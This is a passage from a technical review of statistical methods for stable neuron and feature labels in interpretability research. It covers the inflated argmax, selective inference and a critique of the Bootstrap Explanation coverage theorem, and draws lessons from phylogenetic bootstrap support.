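Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, aim instead to keep the output from depending on any single observation. They delete one observation, rerun the analysis and check whether the old and new sets of labels have any label in common. A procedure is stable if the two sets have no label in common for at most a small share δ of the observations.

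The inflated argmax turns a list of scores into a set of labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, and the rule keeps every label that could lead all the others by ε/√2 if the list of scores moved by a distance of less than ε. With two serious contenders, it keeps the runner-up if its score is within ε/√2 of the leader's. Keeping every label within that margin of the leader is simpler and equally stable, but the inflated argmax returns a single label at least as often as any rule that always includes the leader, treats all labels alike and is stable under score changes of the same size.

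The guarantee requires scores that are averages over many resamples. Label frequencies satisfy this, because each resample gives 1 to the winning concept and 0 to the rest. For the naive bootstrap with L possible labels, the theorem then gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \cdot \frac{1 - 1/L}{n - 1} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = 1 - (1 - 1/n)^n \approx 0.632.$$

With 10,000 inputs, a long concept list and ε = 0.05, δ is about 7 percent. The researcher would report a runner-up only if its label frequency was within 3.5 percentage points of the leader's. This assumes enough resamples to measure such a small difference, and 100 is far too few.

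A set that is stable in this sense can still omit the best concept. If two concepts tie exactly, the gap between their label frequencies is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. The rule therefore reports both in only 3.5 percent of datasets, and each has just a 52 percent chance of being in the set. Giving each tied concept a 95 percent chance would require a margin of 90 points, which means keeping any label that wins more than 5 percent of resamples.

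Soloff and colleagues tested their rule, the inflated argmax, on a network trained on 60,000 images to sort photographs of clothing into ten classes. They first averaged predictions over 1,000 random halves of the training data and reported only the top class. For at least one test image, the prediction still changed in 97 percent of the trials in which they deleted a single training image. With the inflated argmax, which returns a set of classes, the sets from before and after the deletion overlapped in every trial for all 10,000 test images. The sets contained 1.018 classes on average, so the added stability made the predictions only slightly less specific.

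### An honest score for the chosen label

Researchers usually want to report both the chosen label and how well it fits. The chosen label's score tends to be too high, and an ordinary interval around it is least reliable when the wrong label was chosen.

Widening the interval to cover all candidates at once does not fully solve this. Neufeld and colleagues simulated data in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal level of 90 percent contained the winner's true value in 98 percent of datasets, but in only 81 percent of the datasets where a worse candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues therefore recommend conditional coverage, which requires the interval to reach its stated level for each possible winner separately.

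A simple method that stays valid under ties is to choose the label on one part of the data and compute an ordinary interval for its score on the rest. The interval is valid however the researcher chose the label, even by informal browsing, as long as the held-out inputs had no influence on the choice. An even split makes the interval 41 percent wider and the choice less reliable. With two concepts and a standardized gap of 2, a researcher using the full dataset picks the better concept 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent using half of it. Running the network on new inputs avoids both losses, and is often easy when the pipeline needs no human annotation.

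Full conditional inference uses the same data for both steps and corrects for the selection. Suppose the scores have independent normal errors with a known standard error σ. The winning score x had to exceed the runner-up's score l, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below l. The 95 percent interval contains every true value μ for which

$$0.025 \le \frac{1 - \Phi\big((x - \mu)/\sigma\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((l - \mu)/\sigma\big)} \le 0.975.$$

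The interval depends heavily on the winner's lead. This formula gives the following limits, with everything measured in standard errors of a single score.

| Lead over runner-up | Conditional interval around the winning score | Interval around the score on a held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −36.9 to +1.0 | ±2.8 |
| 1 | −3.9 to +1.9 | ±2.8 |
| 3 | −2.0 to +2.0 | ±2.8 |

Held-out data are the better choice for near-ties because they give a narrower interval. For a winning accuracy of 0.90 on 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.003. With a lead of 0.1 standard errors, the conditional interval would run from 0.79 to just above 0.90, while an interval from a held-out half would extend only 0.008 either side of the score. The conditional interval becomes narrower than the held-out one once the lead slightly exceeds one standard error. The formula for the conditional interval would need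 adjusting for real concept scores, which are correlated because they come from the same inputs.

Other methods lie between these two. Data carving uses part of the data to choose the label and all of it to compute the interval, with a correction for the choice. Neufeld and colleagues report that it is more powerful than sample splitting, but that software for it is not readily available. Adding a little random noise before choosing the winner prevents the extremely wide intervals. Researchers who need coverage only on average over the possible winners can use the hybrid intervals in *Inference on Winners*, which perform better than purely conditional ones.

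### IoU, AUROC and written descriptions

The split test is simplest for accuracy, where each input contributes its own score. IoU is a ratio of two averages. Let Iᵢ be 1 if input i has both the concept and an active neuron, and let Uᵢ be 1 if it has at least one of them. In a large dataset, the error in IoU is approximately the average of

$$\frac{I_i - \mathrm{IoU} \cdot U_i}{\bar{U}},$$

where Ū is the average of the Uᵢ. Subtracting these values for one concept from those for its rival gives the standard error of the difference, and the test then proceeds as before. AUROC needs a similar calculation, but it compares inputs that contain the concept with inputs that do not, and each concept divides the dataset differently.

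Theory supports applying these methods to quantities other than averages. Mogstad and colleagues note that their method can rank any objects, given valid joint intervals for the differences between them. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, extend the idea of choosing a rival on one part of the data to more general estimated criteria, without assuming a unique best candidate. They note that splitting the data can make the sets larger, and suggest swapping the two parts and combining the results by majority vote to partly offset this.

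These approximations are poor for rare concepts, and splitting the inputs leaves even fewer examples to work with. A concept that occurs in ten inputs has about five examples in each half. If it occurs in only three, a quarter of random splits leave one half with no examples.

Written descriptions require one more split of the data. The researcher must write the candidate descriptions from one group of passages, use a second group to choose which ones to compare, and compare them on a third. Detection accuracy is a plain average over passages, so the split test applies directly. Written descriptions also require more model calls, because the scorer model must judge every candidate on the same passages, whereas a concept list needs no further calls once each concept's presence is recorded.

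The published demonstrations of these methods involve student classifiers, neighborhoods, school systems, clothing photographs and gene activity. They show that the methods work on real data, but not how many labels would remain for a typical neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature.

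## The Bootstrap Explanation method, its guarantee and its measurements

Yan and colleagues designed Bootstrap Explanation specifically for labels, gave it a coverage guarantee and ran it on three image networks. The guarantee's formula differs between the theorem and its proof, and the proof treats resamples of one dataset as if they were separate datasets. Yan and colleagues have posted only one version of the paper, dated 19 December 2025, so neither problem has been corrected.

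### Filling the set of labels

The method first counts each of the K naive resamples as one vote for the label it returned. It then adds labels to a prediction set, from most votes to fewest, until the labels in the set have at least t votes combined. Yan and colleagues used K = 100 and t = 95.

Suppose the votes are 70 for "dog", 18 for "wolf", 5 for "fox", 4 for "cat" and 3 for "bear". The first three labels hold 93 votes, short of the required 95, so "cat" joins the set and brings the total to 97. Any label with six or more votes is always included. When labels tie, the software's sorting order can determine which ones are included.

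The 95 percent is a share of votes and does not by itself mean that the set contains the right label 95 percent of the time. When only two concepts are serious contenders, the two-concept formula for label frequency gives a rate close to 95 percent. If the two tie exactly, the number of votes for either is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. The set leaves out a concept with five votes or fewer, which happens in 6 cases out of 101, or 5.9 percent. If one concept is better, the set leaves it out less often, so the set contains the better concept in at least about 94 percent of datasets, whatever the gap between the two.

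This no longer holds when more concepts tie. If ten concepts tie and their errors are independent, then by a rough calculation about six of them enter the set in a typical dataset, so each has only about a 60 percent chance of inclusion. If 1,000 concepts tie, the chance is at most 9.5 percent, because a set that stops at 95 votes can hold at most 95 labels. This matters little to a reader who wants any good label, since tied concepts fit equally well, but the set is not a complete list of the best labels.

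### The theorem and its two assumptions

The published guarantee does not use this reasoning. It concerns a "desired concept" c* and rests on two assumptions:

1. The desired concept is in the concept set.
2. Its true similarity score exceeds that of every other concept by at least a fixed amount Δ, which is greater than zero.

The second assumption excludes exact ties and defines the desired concept as the one with the highest true score. The guarantee therefore covers finding the top-scoring concept, not whether that concept describes the neuron. For the pets neuron with "pet" missing from the list, the first assumption fails if the desired concept is "pet". If the desired concept is "dog", both assumptions can hold even though the neuron also responds to cats.

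Yan and colleagues then state, as their Theorem 4.1, that

$$P(c^* \in S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i},$$

where S is the prediction set and k(S) is the number of votes it holds. The quantity p bounds the chance that a single labeling run returns the wrong concept. It comes from the paper's margin of error r, which holds for all concepts at once with probability 1 − p when

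$$r\!\left(f, D, \frac{p}{|C|}\right) = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The margin is half the gap, Δ/2, because c* stays ahead of a rival if its own score falls by less than Δ/2 and the rival's score rises by less than Δ/2.

### Checking the sum

The sum should follow from a short argument. If the set misses c*, then every vote in the set went to a wrong concept, so at least k(S) of the K runs were wrong. The set therefore contains c* whenever the number of wrong runs is k(S) − 1 or less. For independent runs, the bound should be

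$$P(c^* \in S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i}.$$

The value of k(S) depends on the resamples, so it is known only afterward. The threshold t replaces it here because t is fixed and k(S) is never less than t.

The sum in the theorem stops at K − k(S) − 1 instead. With 95 of 100 votes in the set, it gives the probability of four or fewer wrong runs, rather than 94 or fewer. The sum at the end of the appendix proof has the same limit but swaps the exponents of p and 1 − p, so it gives the probability of four or fewer *correct* runs. The three versions give very different answers for p = 0.11.

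| Version | Event whose probability it gives | Lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem in the main text | At most 4 wrong runs | 1.1% |
| End of the appendix proof | At most 4 correct runs | Practically 0 |
| Corrected sum, for independent runs | At most 94 wrong runs | Practically 100% |

For independent runs, the main-text version is true but far too cautious, and its guarantee weakens as a set gets more votes, when it should strengthen. The bound would be 99 percent for a set with 80 votes but zero for a set with all 100, such as a single label that every resample returned. The appendix version is worse because it falls toward zero as labeling becomes more reliable.

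The mistake seems to start one step earlier, in an intermediate result in the appendix. This result states a bound on the probability that c* receives at least t votes, but its formula sums the probabilities of t votes or fewer. If the error rate is exactly p = 0.11 and t = 95, the formula gives 98.9 percent, while the true probability for independent runs is 3 percent.

### One dataset behind every vote

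The proof still fails after the sum is corrected. The binomial formula assumes K independent runs, each with an error probability of at most p. Yan and colleagues derive p for a dataset drawn at random from the population, but they apply it to resamples of a single probing dataset. If that dataset happens to favor the wrong concept, most of its resamples do too.

Voting theory has a close parallel. Under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, a majority of independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when jurors all see the same evidence, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. The probing dataset corresponds to the shared evidence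 and the resamples to the jurors, so raising K is like enlarging the jury without giving it new evidence.

An example with two concepts shows the size of the error. Suppose the better one wins on 89 percent of fresh datasets. If each of 100 votes came from a separate dataset, the chance that the better concept would receive five or fewer would be below 1 in 10⁸⁰. With 100 resamples of one dataset, that chance is about 1 in 350 under the two-concept formula. The better concept also trails its rival in 11 percent of datasets, however many resamples the researcher draws. The set still works well in this example because it omits a concept only when the evidence in the dataset is strongly against it, but that reason is unrelated to the binomial formula.

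A single resample also picks the worse concept more often than a fresh dataset would, because resampling adds a second round of error. In the same example, a resample does so 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 11 percent for a fresh dataset. When the score is accuracy, the exponent in the bound on p is half as large for a resample, so the gap Δ has to be about 1.4 times as large to give the same p.

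### A possible repair

The following repair is an unpublished sketch. It separates the chance that the dataset is misleading from the chance that the resamples are misleading once the dataset is fixed. It uses accuracy as the score and relies mainly on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of bounded, independent values is likely to differ from its expected value.

Choose a number γ between 0 and Δ. Call the probing dataset good if c* leads every rival in it by at least γ. The true lead is at least Δ, so a dataset that is not good has understated some lead by more than Δ − γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each rival and added up,

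$$P(\text{dataset not good}) \;\le\; (|C|-1)\, e^{-n(\Delta-\gamma)^2/2}.$$

Now fix a good dataset. Its resamples really are independent of one another, because each consists of n fresh draws from the same fixed collection. A resample returns a wrong label only if it wipes out a lead of at least γ, which has a probability of at most

$$q = (|C|-1)\, e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

The binomial argument is now valid, with q in place of p, and the two parts together give

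$$P(c^* \notin S) \;\le\; (|C|-1)\, e^{-n(\Delta-\gamma)^2/2} \;+\; P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(K, q) \ge t\big).$$

More resamples shrink the second term as long as q is below t/K, but K does not appear in the first term at all.

For 1,198 concepts and 50,000 images, γ = 0.0171 gives a q of about 0.80. Even with q this high, 95 or more wrong votes out of 100 would occur only about twice in 100,000 attempts. The first term therefore dominates the bound, and it falls to 5 percent when the gap Δ is about 0.037. At a gap of 0.03, the bound is uninformative.

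The same assumptions support a much simpler guarantee. On the full dataset, the ordinary pipeline picks c* unless another label scores higher, and the chance of that is at most (|C| − 1)exp(−nΔ²/2). This bound is 5 percent at a gap of 0.020. A researcher who trusts the gap assumption can therefore report one label, without resampling, and have a stronger guarantee than the repaired theorem gives for the whole set. Adding the full-dataset winner to the set, if it is missing, would give the set the same stronger guarantee.

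The gap is also unknown in practice. A researcher could try to show that it is large enough by comparing the top concept's observed lead with the margin of error, but a lead that large already identifies the best concept. A set of labels would be useful when the gap is small, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

Another result in the same paper still holds when concepts tie. With probability 1 − δ, the true score of the chosen concept is within 2r of the best concept's true score, where r is the joint margin at that confidence. For accuracy, with 1,198 concepts, 50,000 images and 95 percent confidence, 2r is 0.021, so the chosen label may not be the best, but its accuracy is at most about two percentage points lower.

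*Certified Circuits* (2026) takes a different approach to the stability of circuits, which are small subnetworks. It runs any circuit-finding algorithm on random subsamples of the dataset and certifies that the result withstands a limited number of edits to that dataset. This guarantee does not require resamples to behave like fresh datasets, but it also does not establish what a fresh dataset would show.

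### How large a gap each score needs

For accuracy, setting the margin equal to Δ/2 and solving for p gives

$$p = 2|C|\, e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

With 1,198 concepts and n = 50,000, p is about 0.11 at Δ = 0.02. At Δ = 0.01 the formula gives 197, though a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless there. Because n and Δ are in the exponent, p falls quickly, from 1 at Δ = 0.0176 to 0.01 at Δ = 0.0223. Two near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", which disagree on 40 of 10,000 images and differ in accuracy by 0.0004, would need about 135 million images before p fell to 0.05. With 20,000 words instead of 1,198 concepts, even Δ = 0.02 is too small to give a useful bound at n = 50,000.

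Yan and colleagues derive margins for four other scores by replacing n with an effective sample size. For precision (the share of active inputs that contain the concept), this is the number of active inputs. For recall, it is the number of inputs that contain the concept, and for IoU, the number that contain the concept, activate the neuron or do both. For AUROC, it is nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. The paper's summary defines the quantities for IoU, recall and precision as shares of the dataset, which would make the margins independent of its size. The appendix derivation for recall shows that they should be counts.

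The table applies the formulas to a neuron that is active on 2,500 of 50,000 images, with 1,198 concepts and p = 0.05. Three-fifths of each concept's images activate the neuron, and the rivals are at least as common as the concept.

| Score | Gap needed, concept in 500 images | Gap needed, concept in 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| IoU | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| Precision | 0.093 | 0.093 |
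| AUROC | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The bound seems to require the smallest gap for accuracy, but concepts also differ less in accuracy than in the other scores. Two concepts that each occur in 50 of 50,000 images can disagree on at most 100 images, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than 0.002, a tenth of the required gap. Individual classes are this rare in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. IoU and precision have the same problem, since a concept found in 50 images cannot exceed 0.02 on either score if the neuron is active on 2,500. For AUROC, even a perfect concept would meet the bound only if every rival scored below 0.34, well under the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Accuracy and AUROC also failed the checks that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on similarity scores, so a smaller margin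 for either would not settle which score to use.

For accuracy, the guarantee is weak largely because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how rarely two concepts disagree. Bernstein's inequality does, through the variance. Suppose the best concept disagrees with each of its 1,197 rivals on 0.2 percent of images and matches the neuron on three-quarters of those. Its accuracy is then 0.001 higher than each rival's. For 50,000 images, the published formula gives a p of more than 2,000, while Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that any rival overtakes it to about 3 percent. A better inequality would make the guarantee useful for many rare concepts, though not for near-ties.

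Neither of the labeling methods in the experiments fits these formulas well. CLIP-Dissect ranks concepts by a form of weighted pointwise mutual information, which is higher for concepts that are more probable on the neuron's active images than on images in general. Yan and colleagues say that a closed-form margin for this score is hard to derive, and instead estimate its error by simulation. On their project page, they also assume that the score lies between 0 and 1, which need not be true of a score built from logarithms. Network Dissection uses IoU but computes it over pixels, and neighboring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem therefore gives no numerical coverage for any of the sets Yan and colleagues report.

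### Frequencies on three networks

The measurements do not depend on the theorem. Yan and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection to two convolutional networks, the older ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base, and to ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. Network Dissection needs a two-dimensional map of activations, so they assigned each of the transformer's internal vectors back to its patch. They report the average label frequency of the top label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90 percent of the resamples, a lower threshold than the 95 votes in their main experiment.

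| Measurement | Labeling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of top label | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Average frequency of top label | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Average set size, 90% of resamples | CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Average set size, 90% of resamples | Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

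When two concepts tie exactly, the leader wins 75 percent of resamples on average, and any true gap between them raises that average. Four of the six averages are below 75 percent, so many neurons must have three or more labels that each win a substantial share of resamples. The set sizes are consistent with this. The 27.8 percent for Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base is even lower than the leader's usual share in a tie among ten concepts with independent errors, which is a little under half.

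An average above 75 percent is harder to interpret. The 79.2 percent for ResNet-50 could arise if one neuron in six returned the same label every time and all the others had two exactly tied leading labels, in which case few labels would be trustworthy. It could also arise if 58 percent of neurons always returned the same label and the rest had a top label at 50 percent, in which case most labels would be stable. Yan and colleagues give only the averages, and a histogram of frequencies across neurons would distinguish these cases.

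They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses information about where in an image a concept appears. That may be true for ResNet-50, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection uses the same kind of information on ConvNeXt-Base and is only about half as stable there as CLIP-Dissect. How the network's activations spread over the image may matter as much as the labeling method.

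In the main ResNet-50 experiment, CLIP-Dissect also gave more abstract labels than Network Dissection, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". It found some plausible labels that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron. These words suggest that CLIP-Dissect was choosing from a longer vocabulary, which alone would produce more near-ties. For their additional ResNet-50 examples, Yan and colleagues gave both methods the same images and concept list, so that comparison is fairer.

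### Running time

Drawing 100 resamples takes much less time than running 100 complete analyses, because the resamples share the same activations. On ConvNeXt-Base with 1,198 concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the bootstrap added 65, an increase of about 30 percent. Memory use rose by about 15 percent. With 20,000 English words, the bootstrap took 349 seconds, longer than the 278 seconds for the activations. Yan and colleagues attribute this to CLIP-Dissect's score, which is slow to compute for long lists, rather than to the resampling.

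If the time grows in proportion to K, 10,000 resamples would take a little under two hours for the short list and almost ten for the long one. The label frequencies would be precise, but it might be better to use those hours to run the network over new images. Bootstrapping descriptions written by a language model would take far more computation, because the resamples can still share activations but the explainer has to write a new description for each one.

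### Whether the sets contain the right label

Yan and colleagues did not test the coverage of their sets against known labels. Their simulations test the paper's other main result, the joint margin of error. In the larger simulation, they generated an artificial neuron and 1,000 concepts with known true scores, picked the concept with the highest estimated score, and measured how far its true score fell below the highest true score. They repeated this 1,000 times for each type of score and dataset size. The shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, and was smallest for accuracy.

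The same simulation could have tested Bootstrap Explanation, because the best concept was known in every run. The researcher would build the prediction set from each artificial dataset and count how often it contained that concept. With 1,000 runs, this would measure a coverage of 95 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. Yan and colleagues generated each concept independently given the neuron's activity, so the list had no synonyms, which would occur together more often than their fit to the neuron alone would predict. A harder test, aimed at the method's weak point, would add groups of synonyms and vary the gap between the leading concepts, including a gap of zero.

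The method could also be tested on real networks by building prediction sets for neurons whose concepts are known and counting how often each set contains the right one. Yan and colleagues used such neurons, from the final layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron represents an ImageNet class, to study how quickly different scores stabilize, but they did not build prediction sets for them. Bykov and colleagues made a similar measurement when they counted how often AUROC named the right class. A set could miss the known class because the dataset happened to be unrepresentative or because the similarity score would rank another concept higher even with unlimited data. Repeating the test on several separate sets of images would help distinguish these causes, because only errors due to chance should vary from one set of images to the next.

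## Resampling frequencies in variable selection and evolutionary trees

Nobody has yet tested Bootstrap Explanation against known answers, but researchers in two older fields have tested similar frequencies this way. Biologists count how often a group of species reappears when they rebuild an evolutionary tree from resampled data. Statisticians count how often a regression procedure selects the same variables. Simulations in both fields show that a resampling frequency can be useful evidence even when it is a poor estimate of what a fresh dataset would give.

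### Bootstrap support for groups of species

Felsenstein (1985) introduced the bootstrap to evolutionary biology in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*. The data form a table with a row for each species and a column for each character, such as an anatomical trait or a position in a DNA sequence. Felsenstein resampled the columns with replacement, kept all the species, rebuilt the tree each time and recorded the percentage of trees in which each group of related species appeared. Biologists call this percentage bootstrap support. He treated support of 95 percent as statistically significant.

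His example used ten fossil horses and nine characters. Ten trees explained the data equally well, and all ten contained the same four groups. But only one of those groups came close to the 95 percent threshold, appearing in 47 of 50 resamples. The other three appeared in about two-thirds of them. A group can therefore appear in all the equally good trees for one dataset but would often be missing from the trees for another.

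Felsenstein cautioned that the bootstrap does not correct a tree-building method that would choose the wrong tree even with unlimited characters. Similarly, the best concept in a list may not be a true description of a feature. Biologists now join hundreds or thousands of stretches of DNA into one dataset. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, describe how the standard bootstrap can then give very high support to wrong groups because it ignores differences in the evolutionary signal between stretches.

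He considered correlated characters the most serious practical difficulty. If 50 characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, he suggested, resamples of 30 would be more appropriate, though a researcher can't know the right number in advance. The smaller resamples here are meant to restore the correct spread, which is not the reason for using them at a tie. Correlation among the earlier 10,000 passages made the variance 2.9 times as large, so resamples of about 3,450 would have roughly the right spread. Resampling whole articles instead doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

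### Tests against known trees

Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, compared bootstrap support with the truth in computer simulations and in a family of viruses whose ancestry was known because researchers had bred them in a laboratory. They asked how well support predicts whether a new sample of characters would give the same group, and how often a group with a given level of support is real.

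On the first question, replication probability, they found that support was unbiased but so imprecise that it was nearly useless unless the true probability was close to 1. The two-concept formula for labels also implies imprecision, but it implies a bias as well, because the better concept's average frequency is below its replication probability.

On the second question, support usually understated accuracy. Under favorable conditions, with evenly balanced trees, equal rates of evolution and moderate amounts of change, groups with at least 70 percent support were usually real at least 95 percent of the time. With very fast or very unequal evolution, support above 50 percent overstated accuracy. Biologists still adopted 70 percent as a general threshold, which Simmons and Norton (2014) trace to the simulations run under favorable conditions. *Survey of Branch Support Methods Demonstrates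 Accuracy, Power, and Robustness* (Anisimova, Gil and colleagues, 2011), a later simulation study, also found the standard bootstrap too conservative.

A calculation with two concepts shows why such a threshold does not carry over from one setting to another. Suppose a label has a frequency of 70 percent, which corresponds to an observed lead of 0.52 standard errors. If every feature had a true gap of h standard errors between its two leading concepts, and either concept was equally likely to be the better one, the odds that the observed leader is the better concept would be exp(2 × 0.52 × h) to 1.

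| True gap in every feature, h | Chance that a label at 70% is the better concept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 96% |

The frequency is the same in each row, but its meaning depends on how common near-ties are. A label with a 70 percent frequency is usually correct when most gaps are large, with an unlucky draw explaining the low frequency, but it is little better than a guess when most gaps are small. Researchers therefore have to calibrate a label threshold on features with gaps similar to those of the features they are labeling, and a threshold for one concept list may be wrong for a longer one.

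### Correcting support for curved boundaries

Hillis and Bull's results began a dispute over whether the bootstrap was biased. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, Felsenstein and Kishino replied that the discrepancy came from summarizing evidence with p-values, not from the bootstrap itself. Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996) defended bootstrap support on similar grounds in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*. Resampling adds a second round of error, so a resampled tree matches the truth less often than the original estimate does, but this would make support biased only if it were meant to estimate how often the method is right. They argued that support is a reasonable first approximation as a measure of confidence, and it has the same Bayesian interpretation as label frequency.

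They also found a real discrepancy between support and an ordinary p-value. Every possible dataset can be pictured as a point in a space divided into regions according to which tree the method would return. Support is the fraction of resamples, scattered around the observed data, that fall in the same region as the observed data. A p-value is based on datasets scattered around the nearest point on that region's boundary instead, and is the fraction of them that fall at least as far inside the region as the observed data.

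Bootstrap support and the confidence level from the p-value agree when the boundary is straight. In one example, the data lie 1.5 standard errors from a straight boundary, and both measures are 93.3 percent. If the competing region is instead a disk of radius 3 at the same distance, support rises to 94.9 percent because the boundary curves away from the data, while the confidence level falls to 91.4 percent. If the boundary curves toward the data, support falls and the confidence level rises.

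Their correction uses a second round of resampling. They applied it to a tree of 11 malaria species, built from 221 positions in an RNA gene, in which one pair of species had 96.2 percent support from 2,000 resamples. They took seven resamples in which the pair had come apart and mixed each with the original data until the result lay exactly on the boundary. From each of these seven points they drew 400 new resamples. The pair appeared in 1,511 of the 2,800, or 54 percent, where a straight boundary would have given about half. With z̃ as the normal score of the support, and z₀ as the normal score of that 54 percent, the corrected score is approximately

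$$\hat z = \tilde z - 2 z_0.$$

A further small adjustment for skewness brought the confidence level to 93.8 percent. The correction can also raise the figure. Another group rose from 77.5 to 87.5 percent, and a doubtful pair rose from 60.9 to 66.2 percent in an analysis of the complete sequences. The correction took about 20 times as long to compute as ordinary support.

For a label scored by accuracy, the resampling frequency tends to understate the confidence that a p-value would give, because the region where the label wins is convex. "Dog", for example, wins where it beats "wolf", "cat" and every other rival. Each comparison contributes one flat boundary, and the region inside all of them can have only a boundary that bends around it.

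### Three-way ties

The correction assumes a smooth boundary, but the boundary has a corner where three trees tie. Susko (2008), in *On the Distributions of Bootstrap Support and Posterior Distributions for a Star Tree*, studied the simplest case, in which four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. Three trees could pair up the species, and all three are equally wrong. Susko proved that each tree's support, its share of the resamples, keeps varying from dataset to dataset however long the DNA sequences are, as a label's frequency does at a tie. Many biologists would instead expect long sequences to give each tree a third of the resamples.

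His formula, for a tree-building method based on distances between species, also shows how correlation affects support. The method chooses a tree if it leads both of its rivals. Let V₁ and V₂ be standard normal with correlation ρ, the correlation between the two leads. In the limit, support is distributed as G(V₁, V₂; ρ), where G is the probability that two further normal variables with the same correlation exceed V₁ and V₂. The formula applies equally to three tied concepts, and the following figures are calculated from it.

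| Tied concept | Its two rivals | ρ | Average frequency | Chance of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | sofa, couch | near 1 | 50% | 5% |
| dog | lamp, bridge | 0.5 | 33% | 0.8% |
| sofa | couch, lamp | near 0 | 25% | 0.1% |

The middle row assumes that the three concepts have independent errors. In the other rows, "sofa" and "couch" share nearly all their errors and split their wins, so "lamp" averages twice the frequency of either, although all three fit equally well. Evolutionary trees have a similar asymmetry. When two of the four species have evolved much faster than the others, ρ approaches 1 for the tree that pairs the fast ones, and that tree receives high support more often. In Susko's simulations with maximum likelihood, another way of building trees, the distribution hardly depended on the rates of evolution.

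The table also explains a result in *Bootstrap support is not first-order correct* (Susko, 2009). A frequency of 95 percent should correspond to a p-value of 0.05, and with two candidates it does. With three unrelated candidates in an exact tie, a given one reaches 95 percent in only 0.8 percent of datasets rather than 5, and the discrepancy remains in larger datasets. Susko's explanation is that a tree on the boundary always has at least two neighbors. He found that support is generally conservative when read as a p-value, and developed adjustments for this in *First-order correct bootstrap support adjustments for splits that allow hypothesis testing* (2010).

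Conservative support values still produce some false positives. When Simmons and Norton simulated species with no true grouping, two common versions of the bootstrap sometimes gave nonexistent groups at least 95 percent support. A third version, which chose at random among trees with almost equal scores in a resample, never gave more than 88 percent. A labeling pipeline could also choose at random between labels with close scores, but the margin for counting them as tied would have to be comparable to the sampling error. If the lead of "dog" over "wolf" typically varies by ten images, treating leads of one or two images as ties would change the result in few resamples.

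### Extrapolating from several resample sizes

Shimodaira (2002), in *An Approximately Unbiased Test of Phylogenetic Tree Selection*, found a simpler way to make Efron and colleagues' correction. His multiscale bootstrap repeats the ordinary bootstrap at several resample sizes n′, some possibly larger than the dataset, and measures the curvature of the boundary from how the frequency changes with n′.

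Let s = n/n′, let d be the distance from the data to the boundary in standard errors, and let c be the curvature, which is positive when the boundary bends around the winner's region. For a result that won on the original data, the theory in Shimodaira and Terada (2019), *Selective Inference for Testing Trees and Edges in Phylogenetics*, gives

$$\text{frequency}(s) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s}} - c\sqrt{s}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad \sqrt{s}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{frequency}) \approx d - cs.$$

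The right-hand side is a straight line in s. The researcher fits the line and extrapolates it to s = −1, which gives a corrected confidence of Φ(d + c), compared with the naive frequency of Φ(d − c). No resample can have a negative size, but extrapolating to s = −1 reverses the sign of the curvature term, as the p-value requires.

Here is an invented label with 10,000 inputs, d = 1.5 and c = 0.3.

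| Resample size n′ | s | Label frequency | √s · Φ⁻¹(frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 97.2% | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 88.5% | 1.20 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 73.8% | 0.90 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 56.0% | 0.30 |

The last column falls by 0.3 for each unit of s, so it reaches 1.80 at s = −1, which gives a corrected confidence of 96.4 percent. A researcher who used only resamples of size 1,000 would be at s = 10, where the label frequency would be about 32 percent if the linear trend continued that far. Using a single small m therefore moves the estimate away from the corrected value. The multiscale method uses small resamples only to find the slope.

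With two concepts, the boundary is flat and the slope is zero, so the last column is the same at every size. The method then returns the naive frequency, which already works as a p-value. With more concepts, the slope reflects how closely other rivals surround the winner, which a single frequency does not show.

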